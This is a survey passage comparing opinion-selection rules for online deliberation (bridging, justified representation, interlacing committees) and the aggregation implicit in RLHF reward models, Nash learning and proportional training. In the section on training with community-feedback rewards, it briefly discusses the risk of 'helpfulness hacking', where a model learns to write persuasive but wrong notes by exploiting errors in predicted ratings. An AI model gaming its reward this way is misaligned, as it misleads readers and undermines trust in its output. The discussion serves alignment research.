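*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, by Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, compares these approaches on six Remesh questions about protest, each with 105 to 307 participants. It calls two of the questions controversial because five opinions chosen at random left more than 20% of participants with nothing they approved. On the other four, random choice left out fewer than 5%.

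The rules they tested were approval counts, the minimum rule across self-reported political leanings, a rule that spreads its choices across the range of opinions, and greedy versions of ordinary and balanced justified representation. They added a rule of their own, which combines balance with avoiding near-duplicates. They measured:

- the share of participants who approve none of the chosen opinions, overall and in the median political group
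- consensus, meaning the highest minimum group approval among the chosen opinions
- how far the least-covered opinion is from its nearest chosen one
- how many of the chosen opinions are redundant

On the controversial questions, bridging consistently left fewer people unrepresented than approval counts, which did no better than random choice. But bridging usually did worse than the rules designed for representation, especially when only two or three opinions were chosen. Bridging scored highest on consensus because that measure is bridging's own score. For larger sets, the rule that spreads its choices sometimes represented more people than either version of justified representation.

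The comparison probably exaggerates the conflict between bridging and representation. Once the representation rules had met their requirement as far as they could, they filled any remaining places at random instead of with the most bridging opinions left. The evidence on bridging also comes from a single set of consultations. Hafid and colleagues repeated the study on votes from the Habermas Machine experiments, but had to leave bridging out because those data don't include political leanings.

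Their written definition of the balanced condition is also stricter than Fish and colleagues' version, because it requires someone in the group to be matched to the exact opinion the group shares. If only one opinion can be chosen and everyone approves the same two, no choice satisfies it. The results don't depend on this wording, because the experiments used a greedy procedure much like the one Fish and colleagues describe.

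### Representation as a constraint

Revel and colleagues combine the two aims by having the platform pick the set of k comments with the highest total bridging score among those that satisfy justified representation. In the 100-person profile with P and Q, justified representation requires including both, which leaves two places for shared statements and lowers the total minimum score from 0.4 to 0.2.

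The price of justified representation is the ratio of the unconstrained total to the constrained one, which here is 2. For the minimum rule, it can be as high as k. It is much lower when people divide into a few groups, each with at least one comment that all its members approve. With g such groups, where g is less than k, the platform can reserve one place for each group's common comment and fill the other places with the k − g most bridging comments. Everyone then has something they approve. The k − g most bridging comments have at least (k − g)/k of the unconstrained total, so the price is at most k/(k − g). With two groups, this bound is 2 for four places and 1.33 for eight.

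Real groups are rarely unanimous. In simulations with two opposed groups, the price stayed close to 1 when members of each group largely agreed. It rose as opinions within each group spread out, then fell again once opinions were so scattered that few groups qualified for a place.

Revel and colleagues tested the approach by choosing eight comments for each of ten Remesh questions about campus protests, from the same data that Hafid and colleagues later used. Their greedy method repeatedly adds the comment approved by the largest number of people not yet represented, as long as at least n/k of them approve it. It then fills the remaining places with the highest-scoring comments.

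| Ranking score | Questions where the top eight already satisfied the requirement | People with no approved comment, before and after | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 3 of 10 | 18%, 5% | 1.05 |
| Minimum rule (left, centre, right) | 5 of 10 | 15%, 4% | 1.06 |
| Text classifier for bridging language | 10 of 10 | 4%, 2% | 1.18 |

Under the minimum rule, requiring representation lowered the total bridging score by roughly 6%. One or two comments were always enough to satisfy the requirement, which left at least six places for bridging.

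The requirement itself accounts for less than the full 6% loss, because the greedy method adds representative comments without checking whether the eight most bridging comments already meet the requirement. They did on half of the questions. If the platform had checked first, there would have been no loss on those questions, and the average loss would have been at most about 3%. However, the platform would also have given up some of the gain in the number of people represented.

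The classifier's perfect record is surprising because it uses only the text, not the votes. Revel and colleagues suggest that the classifier may reach beyond the three political groups, but warn that the result could come from the data. Remesh predicted most of the votes, and its predictions may favour longer comments, which the classifier also tends to score higher.

*Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting with Candidate Qualities* (2026) offers a softer proportionality constraint for cases where each option has a quality score that doesn't come from the votes. Standard proportionality can lose almost all the quality. Under the softer constraint, a group's claim shrinks when the options it agrees on are of low quality, and there is always a set that satisfies the constraint and keeps three-quarters of the best possible total quality. This seems a poor fit for bridging. If the minimum score counted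 as quality, P would have a quality of zero, and the 45 people who approve only P would lose their claim because the other side doesn't support P.

### Bridging as a property of the whole set

A set can also bridge people when its options have overlapping groups of supporters. *Selecting Interlacing Committees* (Dong, Bullinger et al., 2025) gives an example with four voters and two possible committees of four. In one committee, voters 1 and 3 both approve two of the candidates, and voters 2 and 4 both approve the other two. In the other, each candidate has a different pair of supporters, and the pairs link all four voters in a ring. Every voter approves exactly two members either way, so proportional approval voting scores the committees equally, although the first divides the electorate in two.

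Dong and colleagues count the pairs of voters who approve at least one member in common. They prove that if a rule always achieves a share α of the highest possible count and a share β of extended justified representation, then α + β can't exceed 1. If a rule achieves only half of the representation guarantee, groups must be twice as large to be guaranteed the same representation. Dividing the places between the two aims essentially reaches this limit, so no other rule can do much better in the worst case.

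The number of linked pairs is an imperfect measure of bridging, because most pairs may join people on the same side. In the 100-person profile, P and Q link 2,450 pairs without connecting anyone across the divide, while the four shared statements link only 45. Dong and colleagues therefore also count indirect connections, in which one person shares an approval with a second, who shares another with a third. By that measure, P, Q and a single shared statement connect all 100 people, because P and Q each connect the people within one group, and the ten people who approve the shared statement connect the two groups.

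Bielous and Meir (2026), in *Interlacing Committees with Edge-Expansion*, object that counting indirect connections treats a fragile link between two camps the same as broad agreement. They instead score a committee by the weakest division among voters. For every way of splitting off up to half the voters, they count the links that cross the split, divide by the number of voters split off, and take the lowest result. With P, Q and a shared statement, 25 links join the two groups of 50, so the score is 0.5. It would be 50 if everyone approved one common statement.

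This is closer to what bridging means, but it is hard to compute even for a given committee. It also treats two people who approve the same statement as connected, even though they may never meet or learn that they agree.

### Votes nobody cast

All of these methods depend on which people approve the same options, so missing votes are a serious problem. In the Taiwanese consultation on ridesharing, people submitted 197 comments, but the average participant voted on about 5% of them.

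Suppose half the population approves only comment 1 and the other half approves only comments 2 and 3, so each comment has 50% approval. A fair pair must include comment 1. But if nobody votes on more than one of the three comments, comment 1 looks the same as the others in the data. A pair chosen at random then omits comment 1 a third of the time, leaving half the population unrepresented.

*Representation with Incomplete Votes* shows that if a platform decides in advance which comments people will see, then for some numbers of places it needs at least on the order of m¹¹ participants to reliably guarantee justified representation, where m is the number of comments. The platform can avoid this by letting earlier votes determine what later participants see. Halpern and colleagues adapt proportional approval voting to do this, and for a fixed number of places, the number of participants their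 method needs grows only slightly faster than m.

They tested it on 13 Polis datasets, filling in missing votes with predictions and leaving out comments with over 60% approval. With 20 votes per person, their best method produced a set they could certify as satisfying extended justified representation in 83% of cases. Approval voting reached 62% with access to every vote. On comments from two opposed political forums on Reddit, about a quarter of people approved of at most one of the ten comments selected by approval voting. Under proportional approval voting with full information, fewer than 10% did.

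### One policy or a summary of opinion

When a decision binds everyone and only one option can win, justified representation barely constrains the choice. With one place, n/k is the whole electorate, so the condition matters only when everyone approves of the same option. A bridging score or the proportional veto core can still distinguish between the options. Negotiators face this kind of choice when they need a single text, as does X when it chooses a note to put under a post.

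A summary of public opinion, by contrast, needs to show both the main dispute and any agreement across it. A minister who read only the four shared statements from the 100-person profile would learn what ten people think and miss the main dispute. If the minister read only P and Q, they would learn about the dispute but not the few points on which some people from both sides agree. A report with room for several statements can include both kinds.

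Representation should come first when the list is meant to represent the participants, because people whose views are missing from it have reason to reject it. The Remesh results suggest that this need not reduce bridging much, at least with eight places and a few broad groups. The choice is harder with two or three places, and it depends on how readers will use the list. Shared statements are a good start for choosing topics for a meeting where opponents will look for a joint proposal, but representation matters more for deciding whose complaints to investigate.

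## What reward modeling optimizes instead

Developers of language models also have to turn many people's judgments into one ranking. Most use human comparisons to train a reward model that scores each response, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators often disagree about which response is better, so a reward model contains an aggregation rule even if nobody chose one.

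### Fitting scores to comparisons

Annotators usually see a prompt with two responses and pick the one they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model, named after the authors of a 1952 paper, assumes that each response y has a reward r(y), and that the chance of a person preferring y to z is

P(y over z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen over the other. A lead of 1 raises the higher-reward response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Each response gets one reward, whoever is judging it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the fitted rewards as the tastes of a "mythical" user who best explains everybody's choices.

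In an ideal case, this procedure ranks responses by Borda count, a familiar voting rule. This case assumes that annotators compare every pair of responses equally often, that there are unlimited comparisons, and that each response can take any reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof.

The proof considers a small change in r(y). For each rival z, the error of the fit changes in proportion to the gap between the predicted share of people who prefer y to z and the actual share. At the best fit these gaps cancel out, so for every response y,

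the sum over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = the sum over z of the actual share who prefer y to z

Both sums can include y itself, counted as a tie worth one half. The right-hand side is then y's Borda count per person plus one half. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

Ernst Zermelo found the matching condition by 1929, while studying tournament results. Gölz and colleagues note that the link to Borda also applies to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank AI models by fitting the same formula to users' votes.

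### Why this isn't majority rule

RLHF can favor an option other than the majority's first choice, though it sometimes sides with the majority, as critics often say. Suppose 60 people rank x over y over z, and 40 rank y over z over x. A majority puts x first, so x beats each rival by 60 to 40. But x's Borda count is 60 × 2 = 120, while y's is 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140, so y gets the highest reward.

The fitted rewards put y about 0.31 above x, which implies that 58% of people prefer y to x, but only 40% do. Only the gaps between rewards matter, so the model's three rewards give it two independent gaps with which to fit three pairwise results. It can therefore match each response's total wins without matching every pairwise result.

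Without z, x would win by 60 to 40. Nobody ranks z first, but including it makes y win because everyone prefers y to z, while only 60 people prefer x to z. y ranks above x only when z makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses. A language model usually writes those responses, so which of two good answers wins can depend on how often the model writes a particular bad one.

Near-copies cause the same problem here as they do under pairwise disagreement. Halpern, Micha and colleagues describe a repair that gives less weight to responses that say nearly the same thing as many others. The repair requires someone to choose a measure of similarity.

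If developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the rewards, the ranking follows Copeland's rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each response wins, and x comes first. Halpern, Micha and colleagues report that many prominent systems have used majority votes in this way.

In the four-statement example, both methods pick A. The Borda counts are 180 for A, 160 for C, 140 for B and 120 for D, and A also beats every other statement head to head. Forty people rank A last, and none of them approves it.

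The Borda count has a reputation for finding compromises, but it ranks the compromise y above x and the compromise C below A. Replacing x with y gives 60 people an outcome one place lower in their rankings and 40 people an outcome two places higher, for a net gain of 20. Replacing A with C gives 60 people an outcome one place lower and 40 people an outcome one place higher, for a net loss of 20. Because Borda adds up these gains and losses, a compromise wins only when the minority's total gain exceeds the majority's total loss, and no group is guaranteed a minimum.

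### How training magnifies a small lead

The next stage of training raises the average reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. In the ideal case, the new probability of each response is proportional to

old probability × e^(s × reward)

where s sets how hard training pushes towards high rewards. In the four-statement example, the fitted rewards put A only about 0.2 above C and 0.6 above D. If the original model produced all four equally often, training with s = 1 would raise A's share from 25% to 33%. With s = 10, A's share would be 87% and D's about 0.2%.

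A 60/40 split among annotators can therefore become near-uniform output. The responses are ranked the same at both settings, so an axiom that concerns only the ranking holds at both or at neither. Halpern, Micha and colleagues call this narrowing "preference collapse" and connect it with the amplification of majority views.

### What pooled data leave out

A bridging score needs a record of who made each judgment. If there are two equal sides, a response approved by all of one side and none of the other looks the same in pooled approval data as one approved by half of each side, although the minimum rule scores them 0 and 0.5.

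Pooled comparisons can hide the same difference. Here are two invented populations:

| Population | One half ranks | The other half ranks | Response nobody ranks last |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | x, y, z | z, y, x | y |
| Second | y, x, z | z, x, y | x |

Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward. Any other method that uses only the pooled results must also treat the two populations alike. More annotators wouldn't help, because the percentages are already exact.

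Collecting two answers from each person would help distinguish the two populations. Suppose everyone compares x with y and then y with z. In the first population, the people who prefer x to y also prefer y to z, while in the second they prefer z to y. The totals for each comparison are the same in both populations, but the pairs of answers differ.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues survey more general results of this kind. With one comparison per annotator, an indifferent population can look the same as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per annotator are enough, under mild conditions, to recover the mix of preferences in the population. The developer may therefore need only modestly more data, as long as they record which answers came from the same person.

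Group labels can replace some of these records. If annotators report their political leaning, for example, the developer can calculate each side's approval rate from one judgment per person. Without labels, annotators who each see different prompts provide little direct evidence of who usually disagrees with whom, so a model would have to infer their viewpoints across topics.

Comparisons also don't show whether a rater finds either response acceptable. Someone who dislikes both still has to pick one, and their choice looks the same as a choice between two good answers. A developer who wants to use the minimum or product of approval rates should also ask raters whether each response is acceptable.

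### When the reward contradicts everyone

The link to Borda assumes that each response can take any reward. In practice, a reward model has to score responses that were not in its training data, so it calculates rewards from features of the text. In a common design, a language model turns each response into a list of numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of them.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that when rewards are restricted to weighted sums, Bradley–Terry fitting and a broad class of similar methods can violate unanimity by ranking a response above one that every annotator prefers to it. These methods can also reverse a majority ranking that a weighted sum could have reproduced.

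Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with a small example, to which the following adds numbers. One annotator's true score for a response is half its first feature plus its second:

| Response | Features | Annotator's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| c | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |

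The squares of the two weights must add up to 1, so increasing the size of one reduces the size of the other. The fit puts nearly all the weight on the first feature, which clearly separates a from both b and c. Ordering b and c correctly would reduce the error only slightly, because their features are so similar. The fitted reward therefore ranks b above c, although the only annotator prefers c.

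With several annotators, disagreement keeps the reward model's weights small even if nobody imposes a limit on them. If people disagree about responses that differ in some feature, a large weight on that feature makes the model confidently predict choices that many of them didn't make. With small weights, the model can fit a pair poorly even when everyone agrees on it.

Hollender and Kraiczy show that the problem persists for two more flexible kinds of model, polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. They conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and transformers. The proven results are for the worst case, so they don't show how often real reward models contradict a unanimous preference.

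One proposed repair, from Ge and colleagues, replaces the fit with a rule that fills the ranking from the top. It considers responses in order of their Copeland scores and places one next only if a weighted sum can rank it there without contradicting a unanimous preference. The rule satisfies unanimity and majority consistency when each annotator's ranking can come from a weighted sum.

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual fitting method but change the data. If the differences between compared responses are spread evenly over all directions and have equal length, weighted sums satisfy unanimity. Majority consistency can still fail. But they question whether majority consistency is desirable, because it makes the result jump from one side's view to the other's when support crosses 50%.

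A third approach, from Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy's *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), adds a separate correction to each response's reward and finds the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. For a fixed margin between rewards, the worst-case total grows with the square of the number of responses. The corrections also don't carry over to new responses, so a second version improves the weighted sum itself. On data from a deliberation experiment, this version had 16.12% fewer violations than a weighted sum fitted by Bradley–Terry.

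Nasipuri and colleagues also show that a reward model can be unable to rank a compromise first. If three responses lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature, a weighted sum can rank them only in that order or its reverse. If the feature were political slant, the middle response could never come first, even if everyone preferred it. This failure is less likely in real models, which use many features.

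Adding features has its own drawback, according to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026). Suppose majority preferences among three responses form a cycle. A model detects the cycle only if it can distinguish all three responses, but then it can't fit the cycle, because no set of scores puts each response above the next all the way round. On three real preference datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

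The unrestricted Borda count compares well with the bridging rules on several axioms. It satisfies anonymity, unanimity and reinforcement, but it fails the majority criterion and is sensitive to copies. Reward modeling can lose unanimity because it scores many responses with a limited formula, so a model trained to predict bridging scores could lose it too. A bridging score calculated directly from votes avoids this problem, but it exists only for responses that people have voted on.

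### Nash learning and lost welfare

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the single score with a game between two language models, each trained to produce the response that more people prefer. The solution is a model that no rival beats on average. For a fixed list of responses, with no penalty for diverging from the original model, this solution is the result of a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which can assign probabilities to several responses instead of picking one winner.

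If a Condorcet winner exists, it gets a probability of 100%, so Nash learning picks x in the three-response example and A among the four statements. In the cycle with three equal groups from the first section, each option gets a third. Despite the name "lottery", the method doesn't guarantee minorities a share. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that with two responses, the one preferred by even a tiny majority gets all the probability. The same happens in RLHF when training optimizes the reward strongly enough.

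Gölz and colleagues compare the methods by how well each serves the average user. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a parameter β controls how reliably people choose the response they like better.

Some loss is unavoidable, because comparisons reveal little about how much people care. Suppose 60 people value x at 0.5 and y at 0.3, while 40 value x at 0 and y at 1. With β at 10, x wins about 53% of comparisons, so RLHF and Nash learning both choose it, even though its average utility is 0.30 and y's is 0.58.

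If each person makes one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least about β/2. When β is 5, the exact bound is about 2.5, so every method can deliver as little as about 40% of the best possible average. Nash learning matches this lower bound. The Borda count's distortion is at least about β and at most on the order of β².

The gap widens when the model has to stay close to its starting point, as it does in practice. Nash learning keeps its guarantee, while RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. If the two responses in a comparison aren't drawn independently, RLHF's distortion can be unlimited even for a fixed β.

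This is a strong argument for Nash learning if the aim is average welfare and the main worry is the worst case. It doesn't show that Nash learning protects minorities, because average welfare can be high while one group gets nothing. Among the four statements, Nash learning always returns A.

### Maximin and proportional training

Other methods build protection for groups into training. Kim and colleagues describe work that maximizes the satisfaction of the least satisfied group of annotators, and note that such methods generally require the groups to be known. This work applies maximin over groups to a language model, and the result changes because the model can vary its answers.

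With the approval rates from the four-statement example, the best policy produces C 40% of the time and D 60% of the time. Group one's expected approval is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60, and group two's is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.60. Both exceed the 0.55 that B would give each group, so the policy never produces B.

A bridging reward based on the minimum rule would pick B. This reward takes each response's lowest group approval rate and then averages over responses, while maximin training averages each group's approval over responses and then takes the lowest average. The mixture of C and D scores 0.60 under maximin training but only 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.36 under the bridging reward. A model can score well under maximin training by favouring different groups in different responses, but a person who asks one question sees only one of those responses.

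Kim and colleagues want each response's probability to reflect the share of people who rank it first. An exact match would give A 60% and D 40%, but pooled comparisons don't reveal first choices. Their method therefore uses an upper limit on the share of people who could rank each response first, which is the response's support in its worst head-to-head contest. For example, at most 40% of people can rank C first, because 60% prefer A to it. The method then divides each limit by the sum of the limits to get the probabilities.

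The limits are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for each of the others, so A gets 33% and B, C and D get 22% each. Nobody ranks B or C first, but the pooled data can't rule out that some people do. In the three-response example, the method recovers the true shares exactly, 60% for x and 40% for y.

Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee even weak proportionality and also always choose the Condorcet winner. They measured the trade-off on film rankings from 1,297 people. RLHF's choices beat a random film in 78% of comparisons and Nash learning's in 77%, but both methods gave at least one group's favourite no chance of being chosen. The most proportional setting of their new method won 60% of those comparisons, and every group's favourite got at least 49% of its proportional share.

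On a small language model asked about favourite colours, the same setting won 62% of comparisons, while a standard method won 86%. Under that setting, the worst-served favourite colour got only about 9% of its proportional share, so the guarantee was much weaker in this test than perfect proportionality.

The methods can be compared on the four statements if training pushes as hard as possible and the responses are limited to A, B, C and D:

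| Training objective | What it maximizes | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward | Average share of wins against the other responses | A |
| Bradley–Terry after majority votes | Number of head-to-head wins | A |
| Nash learning | Share of wins against the toughest rival policy | A |
| Maximin over groups, using approvals | Expected approval in the least satisfied group | C 40%, D 60% |
| Population-proportional training | The smallest guaranteed fraction of any first-choice share | A 33%, B, C and D 22% each |
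| Minimum rule as a reward | Average of each response's lowest group approval rate | B |

### Training on a bridging reward

The most direct proposal for training on bridging comes from researchers who include members of the Community Notes team. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, call it reinforcement learning from community feedback. Language models would write notes alongside people, and only people would rate them. The ratings would then help to train the models in three steps:

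1. A reward model predicts how various types of users would rate a draft note.
2. The system calculates the note intercept that those ratings would produce.
3. Training adjusts the language model to write notes with higher predicted intercepts.

The design keeps predictions for different users separate until the second step, so it preserves the information that an ordinary reward model discards. Li and colleagues present it as a research agenda and report no trained model.

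The note intercept is also a weak bridging reward because, in the idealized case, it only averages the two sides' approval rates. Community Notes relies on a high threshold to exclude one-sided notes. A training reward has no threshold unless someone adds one, so a model could raise its score by winning more approval from the side that already favors it. Using the lower of the two predicted approval rates as the reward would remove that incentive.

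Li and colleagues also worry that a model might learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong, which they call "helpfulness hacking", or settle on a bland style that offends nobody. To prevent blandness, they suggest rewarding novelty as well. Errors in the predicted ratings would add to the risk of helpfulness hacking, because training tends to find drafts whose predicted score is too high. Predictions for a side that has supplied few ratings would be the easiest to exploit.

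X has moved partway towards this design with collaborative notes, which a language model drafts and revises in response to contributors. De, Slaughter and colleagues analyzed 19,146 of these notes and 211,850 pieces of human feedback. In Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026), X's Keith Coleman describes the feature as a way to make models smarter through "continuous learning from community feedback". That could mean training on written suggestions, ratings or the bridging score.

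In a field trial on X, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) used the bridging score to judge finished notes from a language model. The model's notes earned helpful status 13.07% of the time, a higher rate than 84.7% of human writers achieved. In a separate comparison of individual notes, human notes earned that status more often, but only 1.12% of the model's notes were rated not helpful, against 4.13% of the human ones. The model's notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings, which lowers their scores. The trial shows that a model can write notes that pass a bridging test, but it did not test the effects of training a model to pass it.

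Some similar-sounding work has a different objective. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) also uses the name reinforcement learning from community feedback, but its signal is citations, which measure a paper's popularity, not who disagrees with whom. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) rewards political balance as scored by another language model. On its five-point scale of bias, a balanced response earns 4, a slightly slanted one 2 and a strongly slanted one 1. This method needs no voters, but it replaces the approval of opposing sides with a single model's assessment of balance.

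*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) comes closer to a bridging reward, although it evaluates models rather than training them. People on both sides of political issues rated responses written from a liberal, a conservative or a balanced perspective. Average approval was around 0.75 when the response took the rater's side and below 0.5 when it took the other. The target for each issue is the response with the highest equal approval from both sides. The same ratings could supply a minimum-rule reward, which would rank any response scoring at least 0.5 with both sides above a typical partisan one.

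### Choosing an objective

Average satisfaction is a sensible aim when people's preferences differ in strength and nobody's losses are especially serious. If most users like short recipes and a few like long ones, a model that usually writes short recipes does little harm. But the average ignores how benefits are spread. Halpern, Micha and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but the product of the two halves' utilities is 4 for the first and 3 for the second.

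Majority rule is easier to justify to the people it affects, because more of them prefer its choice to any rival. That justification is strongest when a group has to make one decision and everyone can vote. Annotators are rarely a representative electorate, and a language model can give different people different answers, so it doesn't have to give everyone the responses a majority prefers. Personalization takes this furthest, though Halpern, Micha and colleagues warn that it could reinforce users' existing views.

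The case for bridging is strongest on contested questions where people on every side get the same default answer. A 60/40 split among annotators is a poor reason to give everyone the majority's side. Since approval from both sides doesn't guarantee accuracy, a bridging reward seems better suited to framing and tone than to factual content, which needs a separate check. It would add little on coding questions, where political disagreement is usually irrelevant.

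A developer could also combine the objectives by maximizing the ordinary reward among responses that reach some minimum approval in every group. Among the four statements, this rule selects A with no minimum, C with any minimum up to 30%, and B with a minimum above 30% and up to 55%. No statement qualifies above 55%, so the developer would have to lower the minimum or find a better response.
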